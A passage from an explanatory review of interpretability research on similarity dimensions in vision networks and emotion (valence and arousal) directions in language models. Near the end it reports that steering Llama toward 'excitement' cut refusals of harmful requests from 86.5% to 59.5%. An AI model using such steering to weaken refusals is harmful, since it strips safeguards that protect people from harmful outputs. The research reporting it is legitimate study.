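So a model's choices contain some information about its own activations, but not much beyond what can be learned from other models. Yet a simple classifier using only forced-choice similarities could identify which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time. Since the regression gains were small, much of what makes the choices recognisable may come from how a model answers rather than how its activations are arranged.

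A weak correlation between the similarities in a model's choices and those in its activations doesn't prove that the model lacks the dimensions found in its choices. Cosine similarity uses every direction in activation space, including those that encode grammar or spelling, while a choice between dog, cow and hammer may depend on only a few. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish the dimensions, because rotating them leaves the similarities unchanged. Du and colleagues derived the dimensions they named from the choices, using the constraints of non-negativity and sparsity. Neither study changed an activation to test whether the choices would change.

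## Photographs in the activations of vision networks

An image classifier outputs only a category, such as a breed of dog, so researchers can't ask it which of three photographs is the odd one out. Instead, they can compute a choice from its activations. They run each photograph through the network separately, measure how similar each pair of activations is, and count the photograph outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. The language model's choices in the previous section agreed only loosely with its activations, but these choices are computed from the activations, so dimensions that explain them also describe how the activations are arranged.

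The drawback is that the researchers decide what counts as similar. For example, three activations might be (4, 4), (2, 0) and (1, 0). By dot product, the first and second are the most similar pair, with 8 against 4 for the first and third and 2 for the second and third, so the third is the odd one out. By cosine, the second and third are the most similar because they point in the same direction, so the first is the odd one out. An image classifier never compares three pictures in its normal work, so neither answer is more faithful to the network.

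Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used dot products in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. They mainly studied VGG-16, a 2014 network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer for each of 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects that people had judged. The photographs form about 2.3 trillion triplets, so the team computed the choices for a random 20 million.

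### Fitting dimensions to computed choices

The fitting method was VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings). Like SPoSE, it predicts choices from dot products of non-negative loadings, but it estimates a bell curve for each loading instead of a single number. The width of the curve shows how uncertain the loading is. The fit balances the error in predicting choices against the curves' distance from a prior, an assumption about the loadings made before seeing any data.

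The prior is a mixture of a narrow spike at zero and a wide, low slab, which encodes the assumption that most loadings are practically zero and the rest could be almost any size. SPoSE's penalty also shrinks large loadings, whereas the slab barely shrinks them. VICE started with 150 dimensions and dropped those on which fewer than five images reliably loaded. The team repeated the fit from 32 random starts and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most consistently in the other runs.

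The 70 dimensions from that run accounted for 84.03% of the variation in similarity between images. The same method found 68 dimensions in the human choices, which accounted for 82.85% of the variation, or 91.20% of the maximum possible given the reliability of those choices. VGG-16's computed choices never vary, so inconsistency can't explain the missing 16%. It must come from structure that 70 dimensions can't express or from loadings that 20 million choices don't determine precisely.

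None of the 4,096 numbers in this layer is ever negative, so the layer is already a non-negative table that reproduces its own dot products exactly. The 70 dimensions are notable because they nearly reproduce those dot products with about one column for every 58 in the original.

### More visual than semantic

Two experts, who did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network, rated each one as visual (round, green, stringy), semantic (food, technology), a mixture, or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. The language models in the previous section leaned towards semantic dimensions, with few or none for colour.

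Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in four networks besides VGG-16. The bias was smaller but still present in one of them, CLIP, even though its training on captions might be expected to make it sort images by meaning. Within VGG-16, earlier layers had an even stronger visual bias than the second-to-last one.

People made nearly the same choices on 300 triplets whether the team told them to attend to the object or to the whole image. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872, indistinguishable from the ceiling of 0.874 within the object group. Ignoring the rest of the picture, which a network cannot do, therefore probably doesn't explain why people looked more semantic. Word vectors built only from text gave similar results when the team used them to predict each dimension, which suggests that the raters' own leanings don't explain it either.

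### Dimensions that pass the tests and still mislead

To find out what drives a dimension, Mahner and colleagues needed its value for new or altered images, so they fitted a linear regression from the 4,096 activation values to each of the 70 dimensions. The regressions explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension and more than 85% for most. Each dimension therefore corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, which couldn't be learned from a commercial language model's choices. The regressions don't show that later layers use these directions, and the directions need not be perpendicular.

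With this link from pixels to dimensions, the team ran three kinds of test:

- Heat maps marked the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension, and these were usually the parts that its label would suggest.
- An image generator produced new pictures that scored as high as possible on one dimension. The team drew 100,000 random images, picked the highest-scoring ones and adjusted them step by step to score higher still. The results looked like what the labels described.
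- Edits to single properties, such as turning a white toilet black, making bottles curvier or replacing the background behind a manhole, moved the relevant dimensions largely as predicted.

The labels were partly wrong, even though all three tests supported them. When the team compared each dimension with its closest human counterpart, the best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and their top images looked much alike. The paired dimensions differed on images that scored high on one and low on the other. VGG-16's "animal" dimension had very low values for some photographs of animals and high values for cages, mesh and natural objects that weren't animals. Its "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

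The tests missed this because an image optimised to score high shows only that an animal is sufficient for a high score. It doesn't show what else is sufficient, or whether every animal scores high. A heat map on a photograph of a dog has the same limitation. Finding the cages requires going through images that should score low according to the label. Edits are a stricter test because they can separate properties that usually occur together, but the team presented them as examples, not as a systematic survey of all 70 dimensions. Edits also alter the photograph and not the activation, so they show what a dimension responds to but not how it affects the network's output.

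Agreement in choices can also hide the mismatch. For 10 million triplets, the team removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizeable fraction of them, VGG-16 and people picked the same odd one out for different reasons. A correctly predicted choice can therefore result from the wrong dimension.

### Factoring a table of similarities

Sampling triplets is a detour when the activations are available, because the similarities can be computed directly. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* starts from the table of similarities itself. Its method, SRF, looks for a table of loadings $W$, with a row for each object and a column for each dimension, such that

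$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \geq 0$$

The similarity of two objects is again the dot product of their loadings. A small example with two dimensions shows how much difference it makes to forbid negative loadings. Each number on the diagonal is an object's similarity to itself.

| | Apple | Bread | Soup tin | Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bread | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup tin | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
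| Spanner | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Apple and spanner have a similarity of 0. Products of loadings can't be negative and so can't cancel out, which means the two objects can't both have nonzero loadings in the same column. Each object's similarity to itself is 4, or 2 × 2, so apple must have the loadings (2, 0) and spanner (0, 2). The soup tin has a similarity of 2 to each of them, so its loadings are (1, 1). Bread has a similarity of 2 to apple and 0 to spanner, so its loadings are (1, 0). These loadings also give the correct values for all the other entries, including the tin's similarity to itself, 1 + 1 = 2. Only the order of the columns can still change. Someone might label them "food" and "metal".

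Real tables are not exact and often have gaps. SRF therefore minimises the squared errors over the known entries only:

$$\min_{W \geq 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\bigl(S_{ij} - (WW^{\top})_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is known and 0 if it isn't. Unknown similarities therefore add nothing to the error, but the fitted $W$ still predicts them. In simulations, masking them worked better than filling them in with guesses before fitting.

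The minimisation is difficult because the loadings multiply each other, so SRF keeps a complete working copy of the similarity table and alternates between two steps. First it adjusts $W$, one loading at a time, to match the copy. Then it updates the copy, setting each known entry to a compromise between the measured value and the value $W$ predicts, and each missing entry to the prediction alone. A running correction for past disagreements pushes the copy and $WW^{\top}$ together. Different random starts can lead to different solutions, so the SRF paper uses 30 starts and keeps the most typical result.

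The similarities themselves need not be dot products. For activations that include negative numbers, SRF uses

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two activations and $\sigma$ is 0.4 times the median distance. Two objects at the median distance then have a similarity of only 0.04, and two at half that distance have 0.46. Most of the table is close to zero and the dimensions mainly describe groups of near neighbours. A property that varies gradually over all the objects, as size might, has little chance of appearing as a single column.

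### How many columns?

SRF sets the number of columns, called the rank, by cross-validation, as it did for the human choices. Predicting hidden entries in a similarity table is easier than it looks.

Suppose the hidden entry is the 1 for bread and soup tin. The visible entries already determine it. With apple and spanner as reference objects,

$$S_{\text{bread, tin}} = \frac{2 \times 2}{4} + \frac{0 \times 2}{4} = 1$$

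Each term multiplies the two objects' similarities to one reference object and divides by that object's similarity to itself. For reference objects that are similar to each other, the general formula is

$$S_{pq} = S_{p,I}\, S_{I}^{-1}\, S_{I,q}$$

where $I$ is a set of as many reference objects as there are dimensions, $S_I$ is their own small similarity table, and $S_{p,I}$ and $S_{I,q}$ are the similarities of objects $p$ and $q$ to them.

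So a hidden entry can follow from the visible ones, in which case predicting it is no evidence of generalisation. The SRF paper calls this information leakage. It inflates the estimated rank because a table that two columns reproduce exactly can also be reproduced with three or ten. In the example, bread's similarity to apple is the highest its length permits, so bread's loadings must be exactly half of apple's regardless of the number of columns, and every rank from two upwards predicts the hidden 1. The error falls to zero at the true rank and stays there at higher ranks. Because nothing penalises the extra columns, small chance differences in the fit can favour a larger rank.

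The leak gets worse as tables grow. For $n$ objects and $r$ dimensions, a well-chosen set of $nr - r(r+1)/2$ pairs determines all the others if the self-similarities are known. This set contains five of the six pairs in the example, but only about 73,000 of 1.7 million pairs, or 4%, for 1,854 objects and 40 dimensions. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the pairs.

To prevent this leak, SRF thins out the table before cross-validation. It looks for the smallest share of pairs that preserves at least 90% of the table's main structure, and arranges the folds so that each fit sees about that share. According to the paper, this keeps the number of visible entries below the point at which they determine the rest. For CLIP, however, the share is 71%, which is not much below the usual 80% and is still about 17 times the minimum needed to determine the rest. Randomly chosen pairs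 are less informative than well-chosen ones, so more of them are needed, but the theory gives no exact factor, so it is hard to be sure that the visible entries don't still determine the hidden ones.

The better evidence comes from artificial tables with a known number of dimensions, where the procedure estimated that number more accurately than two older methods, parallel analysis and the scree test. The comparison didn't include ordinary cross-validation, so how much the thinning contributes remains unclear. The artificial tables also had a true rank to find. Similarities computed from a network's activations contain no measurement error, so every small deviation from 40 dimensions reflects the network itself. For these similarities, the chosen rank marks where more columns stop improving prediction, not how many properties the network encodes.

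### Results on eight datasets

The SRF paper applies the method to human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and one artificial network, CLIP.

| Data | Items | Dimensions | Share of variance (R²) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human arrangement of 92 images | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | over 0.99 |
| Human similarity ratings, animals | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| Human similarity ratings, mixed images | 120 | 6 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
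| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CLIP activations | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Human brain scans, natural scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Human word associations | 8,647 | 268 | not applicable | 0.94 |

The median R² is 0.88 over the seven datasets in which nearly all pairs have a value. Only 1.27% of pairs have a value in the word associations, so the paper instead tests whether the dimensions distinguish associated pairs from unassociated ones. Given one of each, they rank the associated pair higher 95% of the time.

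The ranks range from 2 to 268 and reflect the datasets as much as the judges. Ninety-two images of faces, bodies and objects yield little more than a distinction between animate and inanimate things, though the same people would surely make finer distinctions among more varied items. The low R² for the odd-one-out choices is probably due to noise in the table. With 4.7 million choices, each pair of objects appeared together only about eight times, so the proportion of times people kept the pair together is a rough estimate.

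Reliability measures whether the same dimensions appear when the method starts from different random values. The procedure uses half of the objects to match dimensions between two runs, then correlates the matched dimensions on the other half so that the matching doesn't inflate the correlation. High reliability rules out dimensions that appear by chance in one run, but not those that the method itself reliably imposes, because every run uses the same data and rules.

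Splitting a table into dimensions can also make it easier to test a hypothesis. The conventional test correlates the whole table with the one the hypothesis predicts, for instance high similarity among animals and low similarity elsewhere. This test can miss a real but minor property because the table also reflects many others. In simulations, SRF compared each such property with a single column and detected it at much higher noise levels than the conventional test could. But these simulations supplied the true number of columns, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know.

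### Where the factoring fails

SRF recovers dimensions well when each object loads on only a few of them, and less well as the loadings become diffuse and overlapping. As with SPoSE, non-negative loadings fix the axes only if some objects, like the apple and the spanner, have one property and none of the other. Otherwise, SPoSE and VICE rely on a penalty that favours zeros. SRF has no such penalty, so its error measure does not favour one set of axes over a slightly rotated one. SRF therefore has the most difficulty with concepts that all share the same few properties to different degrees.

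Setting the rank too high is also a danger, because SRF can use the extra columns to fit noise. The SRF paper warns that these columns may still look semantically coherent. This is plausible, because people shown the dozen photographs with the highest loadings on a column will look for something they have in common, and they can often find it in a dozen of the 1,854 everyday objects.

The paper nevertheless calls the method fairly tolerant of a wrong rank. It derives a minimum for the relative error in the loadings when the fit uses $r$ columns and the truth is $r^*$:

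$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{r}{r^*}\right)^{1/4}\right)^2$$

Doubling the number of columns gives a minimum error of only 3.6%. This is a lower bound, so the actual error could be much larger, and the result doesn't establish tolerance.

### Which dimensions do networks share?

Looking for dimensions in other networks can help separate real ones from by-products of a single fit. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, factored the similarity tables of 162 vision networks for 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. They used 50 dimensions for each network, 8,100 in total, and matched the dimensions of every pair of networks one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with the dimensions it was matched to, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated fits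 to a single network typically agree only to 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached 64% of the practical maximum.

Online raters then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. A semantic theme, alone or combined with a visual one, appeared in 80% of the most universal dimensions. This qualifies the earlier finding about visual bias. Networks have many visual dimensions, but the dimensions they share most tend to follow object categories. Architecture, training data, training objective and size did not explain which dimensions became universal.

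The team measured how much each dimension contributes to reproducing its network's similarities and found practically no relation to the dimension's universality (a correlation of 0.01). The idiosyncratic dimensions, which are mostly unreadable, matter as much as the shared ones. A grid that keeps only the columns people can name would therefore leave out a large part of the network's similarities.

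Some dimensions may be uninterpretable because 50 is more than some networks need by SRF's own criterion, which gave 40 for CLIP. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the main results held for other numbers of dimensions, and a dimension that only fits noise should contribute less to the similarities than a real one.

### When the best predictor is the wrong model

Most of the evidence so far, for both people and networks, is how well loadings predict held-out choices or similarities. Loadings that predict better are taken to be closer to the truth. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this inference in a setting where they knew the truth.

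They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of the human odd-one-out choices. The fit multiplies a network's activations by a matrix of adjustable numbers before computing similarities. The matrix can stretch, shrink and mix the activations' coordinates, and for a layer with 1,024 numbers it has over a million entries. Fitting raised the networks' accuracy on choices about new images from 37–54% to 51–60%.

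Next they had each fitted network produce artificial choices, with enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as real people's. For each set of choices, they returned to the original activations of all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the choices, and fitted a new matrix for each network to part of the artificial data. They then compared how well the networks predicted choices about images left out of the fitting. If prediction identifies the right model, the network that produced the choices should predict them best.

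The true source often didn't win. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices used for fitting, the true source won less than 20% of the contests. With about 100,000, a typical size for an experiment, it won less than half, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80%. Adding ten more networks lowered the best result to about 70%. In this larger set, the winner was often a different general type of network from the source. It had the same kind of training objective in 73.7% of cases and the same kind of architecture in about 70%, although there were only two kinds of architecture.

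The errors repeatedly favored one version of CLIP over the network that had produced the data. Reducing every network to 500 coordinates didn't help, so differences in the number of adjustable entries did not cause them. Avitan and Golan traced the problem mainly to how much the fitting had changed a network's similarities. A network whose similarities start far from the human ones must change a lot to imitate people. Its choices then look human, and a rival that started closer to the human similarities can learn them more easily than the network that produced them. Networks were also harder to identify as the source of the data when their activations still varied along many directions after fitting.

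Less flexible fitting made the true source easier to identify but lowered accuracy, because the flexibility that helps a network imitate people well also helps it imitate other networks.

The study compared whole networks rather than grids, and its percentages depend on the 20 candidates. But its reasoning also applies to grids, because their loadings are adjustable too. SPoSE's table of 66 dimensions for 1,854 objects has over 122,000 entries, and SRF's 35 dimensions predict human choices almost equally well. A held-out test protects against memorising the data, but it can't show which of two accounts is right if both are flexible enough to learn the same choices. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulated ones, in which the right answer was always among the candidates.

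Researchers who propose a grid could run the same check on it. They would generate choices from their grid and from a rival, fit both grids to each set of choices, and see whether the grid that generated each set fits it better at their sample size. Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing stimuli for which the candidates predict different choices, which can help more than collecting additional data. The triad of father, son and aunt is such a stimulus for the two kinship grids.

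## Emotion words along valence and arousal

Psychologists have long described emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Joy is pleasant and excited, serenity pleasant and calm, fear unpleasant and excited, and gloom unpleasant and calm. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle around these two axes, called the circumplex. Researchers who look inside a language model can therefore start from these two dimensions and from ratings that people have already given to thousands of words.

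### How to build an emotion vector

The best-known study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the central analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant.

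Both studies begin with short stories written by Claude, in which a character feels a given emotion but the text never names it. There are 171 emotions and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each combination, or 205,200 in total. Anthropic didn't release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write a new set to the same design. Gemma then read every story. For each one, Hollowell averaged the activations in a given layer from the 50th token onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Averaging again over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives $\bar{x}_e$, and the emotion vector is

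$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as English grammar and Claude's style. It also removes the topics, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics equally often. Finally, Hollowell took the directions that account for half of the variation in Gemma's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from every vector.

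The resulting vectors make sense in many ways. For example, the nearest neighbours of *afraid* are *scared*, *frightened* and *terrified*. But each vector's name only approximately describes what it responds to, as with the "animal" dimension that responded to cages. When Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents, most of the highest-scoring passages were emotional, but a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both *desperate* and *surprised*. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions scored highest on such tokens even more often, so the vectors do pick out meaningful words to some extent.

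### Two components, one of them insecure

Hollowell chose layer 31 of 46 in advance, to match the depth used for Claude, and ran PCA on the 171 vectors at that layer. The first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The first has *optimistic*, *kind* and *cheerful* at one end and *terrified*, *hysterical* and *frightened* at the other. The second runs from *playful*, *outraged* and *indignant* to *nostalgic*, *serene* and *depressed*. These two components look like valence and arousal, but other directions account for the remaining 60% of the variance.

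Hollowell tested the labels against ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the emotions. Gemma's first component correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.72, and its second with their arousal ratings at 0.67. According to Hollowell, the original study found correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 for Claude, where the two components explained about 27% and 14% of the variance. Forty-five words give only rough estimates (the 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85), so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

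The arousal result is nevertheless less secure than the valence result, because the second and third components are so close in size. PCA chooses its second axis only by how much the vectors vary along it. At an angle $\theta$ from the second axis towards the third, the share of the variance is

$$13.4\cos^2\theta + 11.6\sin^2\theta$$

At 45 degrees, halfway between the two axes, the value is 12.5%, only 0.9 percentage points below the maximum. A slightly different list of emotions could easily move the maximum to another direction.

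We can estimate how easily. Suppose a new list leaves the two shares $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ unchanged, but the emotions' values on the old second and third axes now have a small correlation $r$. The axes that PCA finds then turn by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2r\sqrt{\lambda_2\lambda_3}}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_3}$$

A correlation of $r$ = 0.07 between the second and third axes turns them by about 22 degrees. The same correlation between the first and second axes turns them by only 6 degrees, because the gap between their shares is much wider. In a list of 27 emotions, chance correlations of 0.2 are common, and a correlation that large turns the second and third axes by 35 degrees. The shares also vary by chance from list to list, so the second and third components can swap places.

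Hollowell's data show this instability. When Hollowell repeated the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. Arousal also moved off the second component when the PCA included only the 45 emotions with human ratings. The correlation depends on the layer too, and at layer 26 it is only 0.41 (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary in PCA). The best combination of the second and third components reaches 0.71 at that layer. Adding a component always improves the fit a little, but not usually by that much. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about arousal in the plane of these two components, though neither component necessarily aligns with it. Hollowell counts valence as replicated, but not arousal.

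Some of the valence result doesn't require any processing by the network. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. The first component of these vectors correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.48, presumably because happy stories contain more pleasant words. The second correlated with arousal at only 0.18, so most of the arousal information in layer 31 comes from the model's processing of the text.

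### Letting the model's own ratings choose the axes

Researchers can use ratings to find the direction of the arousal axis if variance doesn't determine it. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rate 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to +1. They then built a vector for each emotion using GoEmotions, a collection of short texts that people had labelled by emotion. Each vector was the mean activation for texts with that label minus the mean activation for neutral texts. They centred the 27 vectors, ran PCA, and looked for a combination of components that reproduced the ratings.

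They fitted this combination with ridge regression. If $z_{ej}$ is the value of emotion $e$ on component $j$, and $y_e$ is the model's rating of that emotion after subtracting the average rating, ridge regression chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_e \Bigl(y_e - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ej}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first part measures the errors in the predicted ratings. The second is a penalty of strength $\lambda$, like the one in SPoSE, but on the squares of the coefficients. PCA makes the values on different components uncorrelated, so each coefficient has a simple solution:

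$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_e z_{ej}\,y_e}{\sum_e z_{ej}^2 + \lambda}$$

If a component's sum of squares $\sum_e z_{ej}^2$ equals $\lambda$, the penalty halves its coefficient. If the sum is a tenth of $\lambda$, the penalty reduces the coefficient to one eleventh. Ridge regression therefore relies mainly on the large components, where noise in the vectors matters less. The valence axis is the sum of the component directions, each multiplied by its coefficient.

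The first component correlated with the model's valence ratings at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with its arousal ratings above 0.54. Ridge regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. For two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the correlations were similar for valence and somewhat lower for arousal (0.79 and 0.81). Sun and colleagues also adjusted the two axes to be perpendicular.

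Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to all 27 emotions, so 0.97 and 0.87 measure how well the axes fit those emotions, not how well they would predict ratings of new ones. Without a penalty, a regression on 26 components would reproduce any ratings of 27 emotions, even random ones. With ten components, it would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 on random ratings. The penalty lowers this, but finding out by how much requires a held-out test, such as fitting the axes to 26 emotions, predicting the ratings of the last one, and repeating this for each emotion.

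Such a test would be especially useful for arousal because its ratings are uneven. Llama gave 24 of the 27 labels a positive arousal rating. Only *sadness* (−0.60) and *disappointment* (−0.47) fell below zero, and these two account for 58% of the variation in the arousal ratings. An axis that only separated them from the other 25 would therefore fit the ratings well.

### The model's ratings or people's?

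Sun and colleagues repeated the fit with human word ratings from the large NRC-VAD lexicon instead of the model's own ratings. The valence correlation stayed at 0.97, while the arousal correlation in Llama rose from 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations fit people's arousal ratings better than its own. The arousal axis also depends on whose ratings define it. Sun and colleagues report only that the cosine between the two versions is above 0.65 across layers and models, so the axes could be up to 49 degrees apart.

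Sun and colleagues then tested the axes from the model's own ratings by projecting Llama's activations for 44,728 new English words onto them and comparing the results with the lexicon. In the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings. They suggest that arousal depends on context that single words don't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who rated the words had no context either. People also disagree more about arousal than about valence, which limits how high the correlation can be.

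A match with human norms can show that a model's activations reflect how people use emotion words, but not how the model itself rates emotions. Only Sun and colleagues used the model's own answers to define their axes, and those answers are still a fairly weak test because the prompts named valence and arousal and explained both scales. A model may have learned from psychology texts how to apply these scales to emotion words without using them in any other task.

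Odd-one-out choices would be a more demanding test, because the question doesn't mention valence or arousal. Llama rated *anger* at −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and *fear* at nearly the same point, −0.70 and 0.80. *Annoyance* is further from both, at −0.63 and 0.68. Given these three words, the two ratings predict that annoyance is the odd one out, whereas many people would surely pick fear. Gemma's full vectors also distinguish anger from fear. When Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten clusters, anger and fear formed two separate families, which were among the most stable of the ten. A third dimension could separate them. Russell and Mehrabian also collected ratings of dominance, or how much in control someone feels, but Hollowell hasn't yet tested that dimension in Gemma.

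### What happens when you push along each axis

Sun and colleagues also added multiples of the axes to Llama's activations at every layer while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. A separate network trained on human ratings scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Push at full strength | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
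| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards excited | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Pushing along the valence axis made the text more pleasant, as expected, but it also raised arousal almost exactly as much as pushing along the arousal axis did. Pushing along the arousal axis left valence unchanged. The two axes are at right angles by construction, so directions that don't overlap can still have overlapping effects on the text.

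Sun and colleagues attribute this to language itself, since people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nonlinear structure in models' activations, which Hollowell describes as the same U-shaped relationship. A correlation can miss this relationship. For example, if three words have valences of −1, 0 and 1 and arousals of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero even though valence determines arousal exactly. Hollowell found only a weak U shape in Gemma.

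The full-strength figures also need some caution. In related experiments at the same strength, Sun and colleagues found that 29% to 71% of the model's outputs no longer resembled normal text when they pushed along the arousal axis, and 84% to 94% when they pushed towards unpleasant. At less than half that strength, fewer than 2% of outputs failed this way.

Those related experiments measured how often Llama refuses requests. A moderate push towards excitement lowered refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, while a push towards calm raised them to 93.5%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect. The proposed explanation is that words that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" and "can't", lie towards the unpleasant and calm side of the plane, while words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here", lie towards the pleasant side. The arousal direction therefore affects refusals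 as well as emotional tone, and a label based on emotion words doesn't cover both.

All six individual emotion vectors that the team tried, including *joy* and *sadness*, raised refusals when added. The vector for *excitement* raised them to 93.8%, although *excitement* has the highest arousal rating of any label and its arousal would be expected to lower refusals. A likely reason is that each vector is the difference between an emotion and neutral text, so it includes whatever distinguishes emotional from neutral writing. The valence and arousal axes describe only how emotions differ from each other, because the team subtracted the average emotion before looking for them.

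### Valence recurs more reliably than arousal

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied Anthropic's method to two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write its own stories about the 171 emotions, and then had both models read both sets. The first component matched human valence ratings in all four combinations. For arousal, the choice of stories mattered more than the choice of model. With the stories written by Gemma, the best correlations were 0.45 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma, but with those written by Apertus they were 0.17 and 0.21. Since both models improved with the same stories, the Gemma stories may simply vary more in how agitated their characters are.

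This study used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, so its vectors are much noisier. Even valence did not stay aligned with one axis. When Gemma-4-E4B processed the Apertus stories, the correlation between valence and the first component peaked early and fell to near zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually. The model probably still distinguished pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but not along the first component.

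Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extended the comparison to models that process both text and images. They used only six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) but seven sources, including stories, photographs of faces and computer-generated scenes. They obtained a set of emotion vectors for each source in each of three models, or 21 sets in total.

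| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 (best component) |
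| Xing and colleagues | Three vision-language models | 6 | 0.90 (median) | 0.58 (median) |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Those for Llama are correlations with the model's own ratings, while all the others are correlations with human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also report the correlation from the best layer, which favours high values, whereas Hollowell chose the layer beforehand. But the correlation is higher for valence than for arousal in every row.

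Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, also found valence easier to predict than arousal, this time with a proper held-out test. They broke down the activations of a Gemma and a Llama model into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned patterns. They then used these features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The models' activations therefore contain information about both properties, but a prediction from thousands of features can succeed even if neither property lies along a single axis.

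The vision-language study covers only six emotions, so its correlations are very uncertain. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance, so the median of 0.58 for arousal is weak evidence. Changing the material altered the arrangement of the emotions more than changing the model did, and this result is more informative. In all three models, disgust was closer to happiness in one set of face photographs than in the other sources.

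Xing and colleagues also steered the models with vectors for single emotions. Adding the anger vector while a model processed a picture of a face made the model more likely to describe the face as angry, even when the vector came from stories rather than pictures. These experiments show that emotion vectors influence what a model writes, but they don't test valence and arousal as separate axes.

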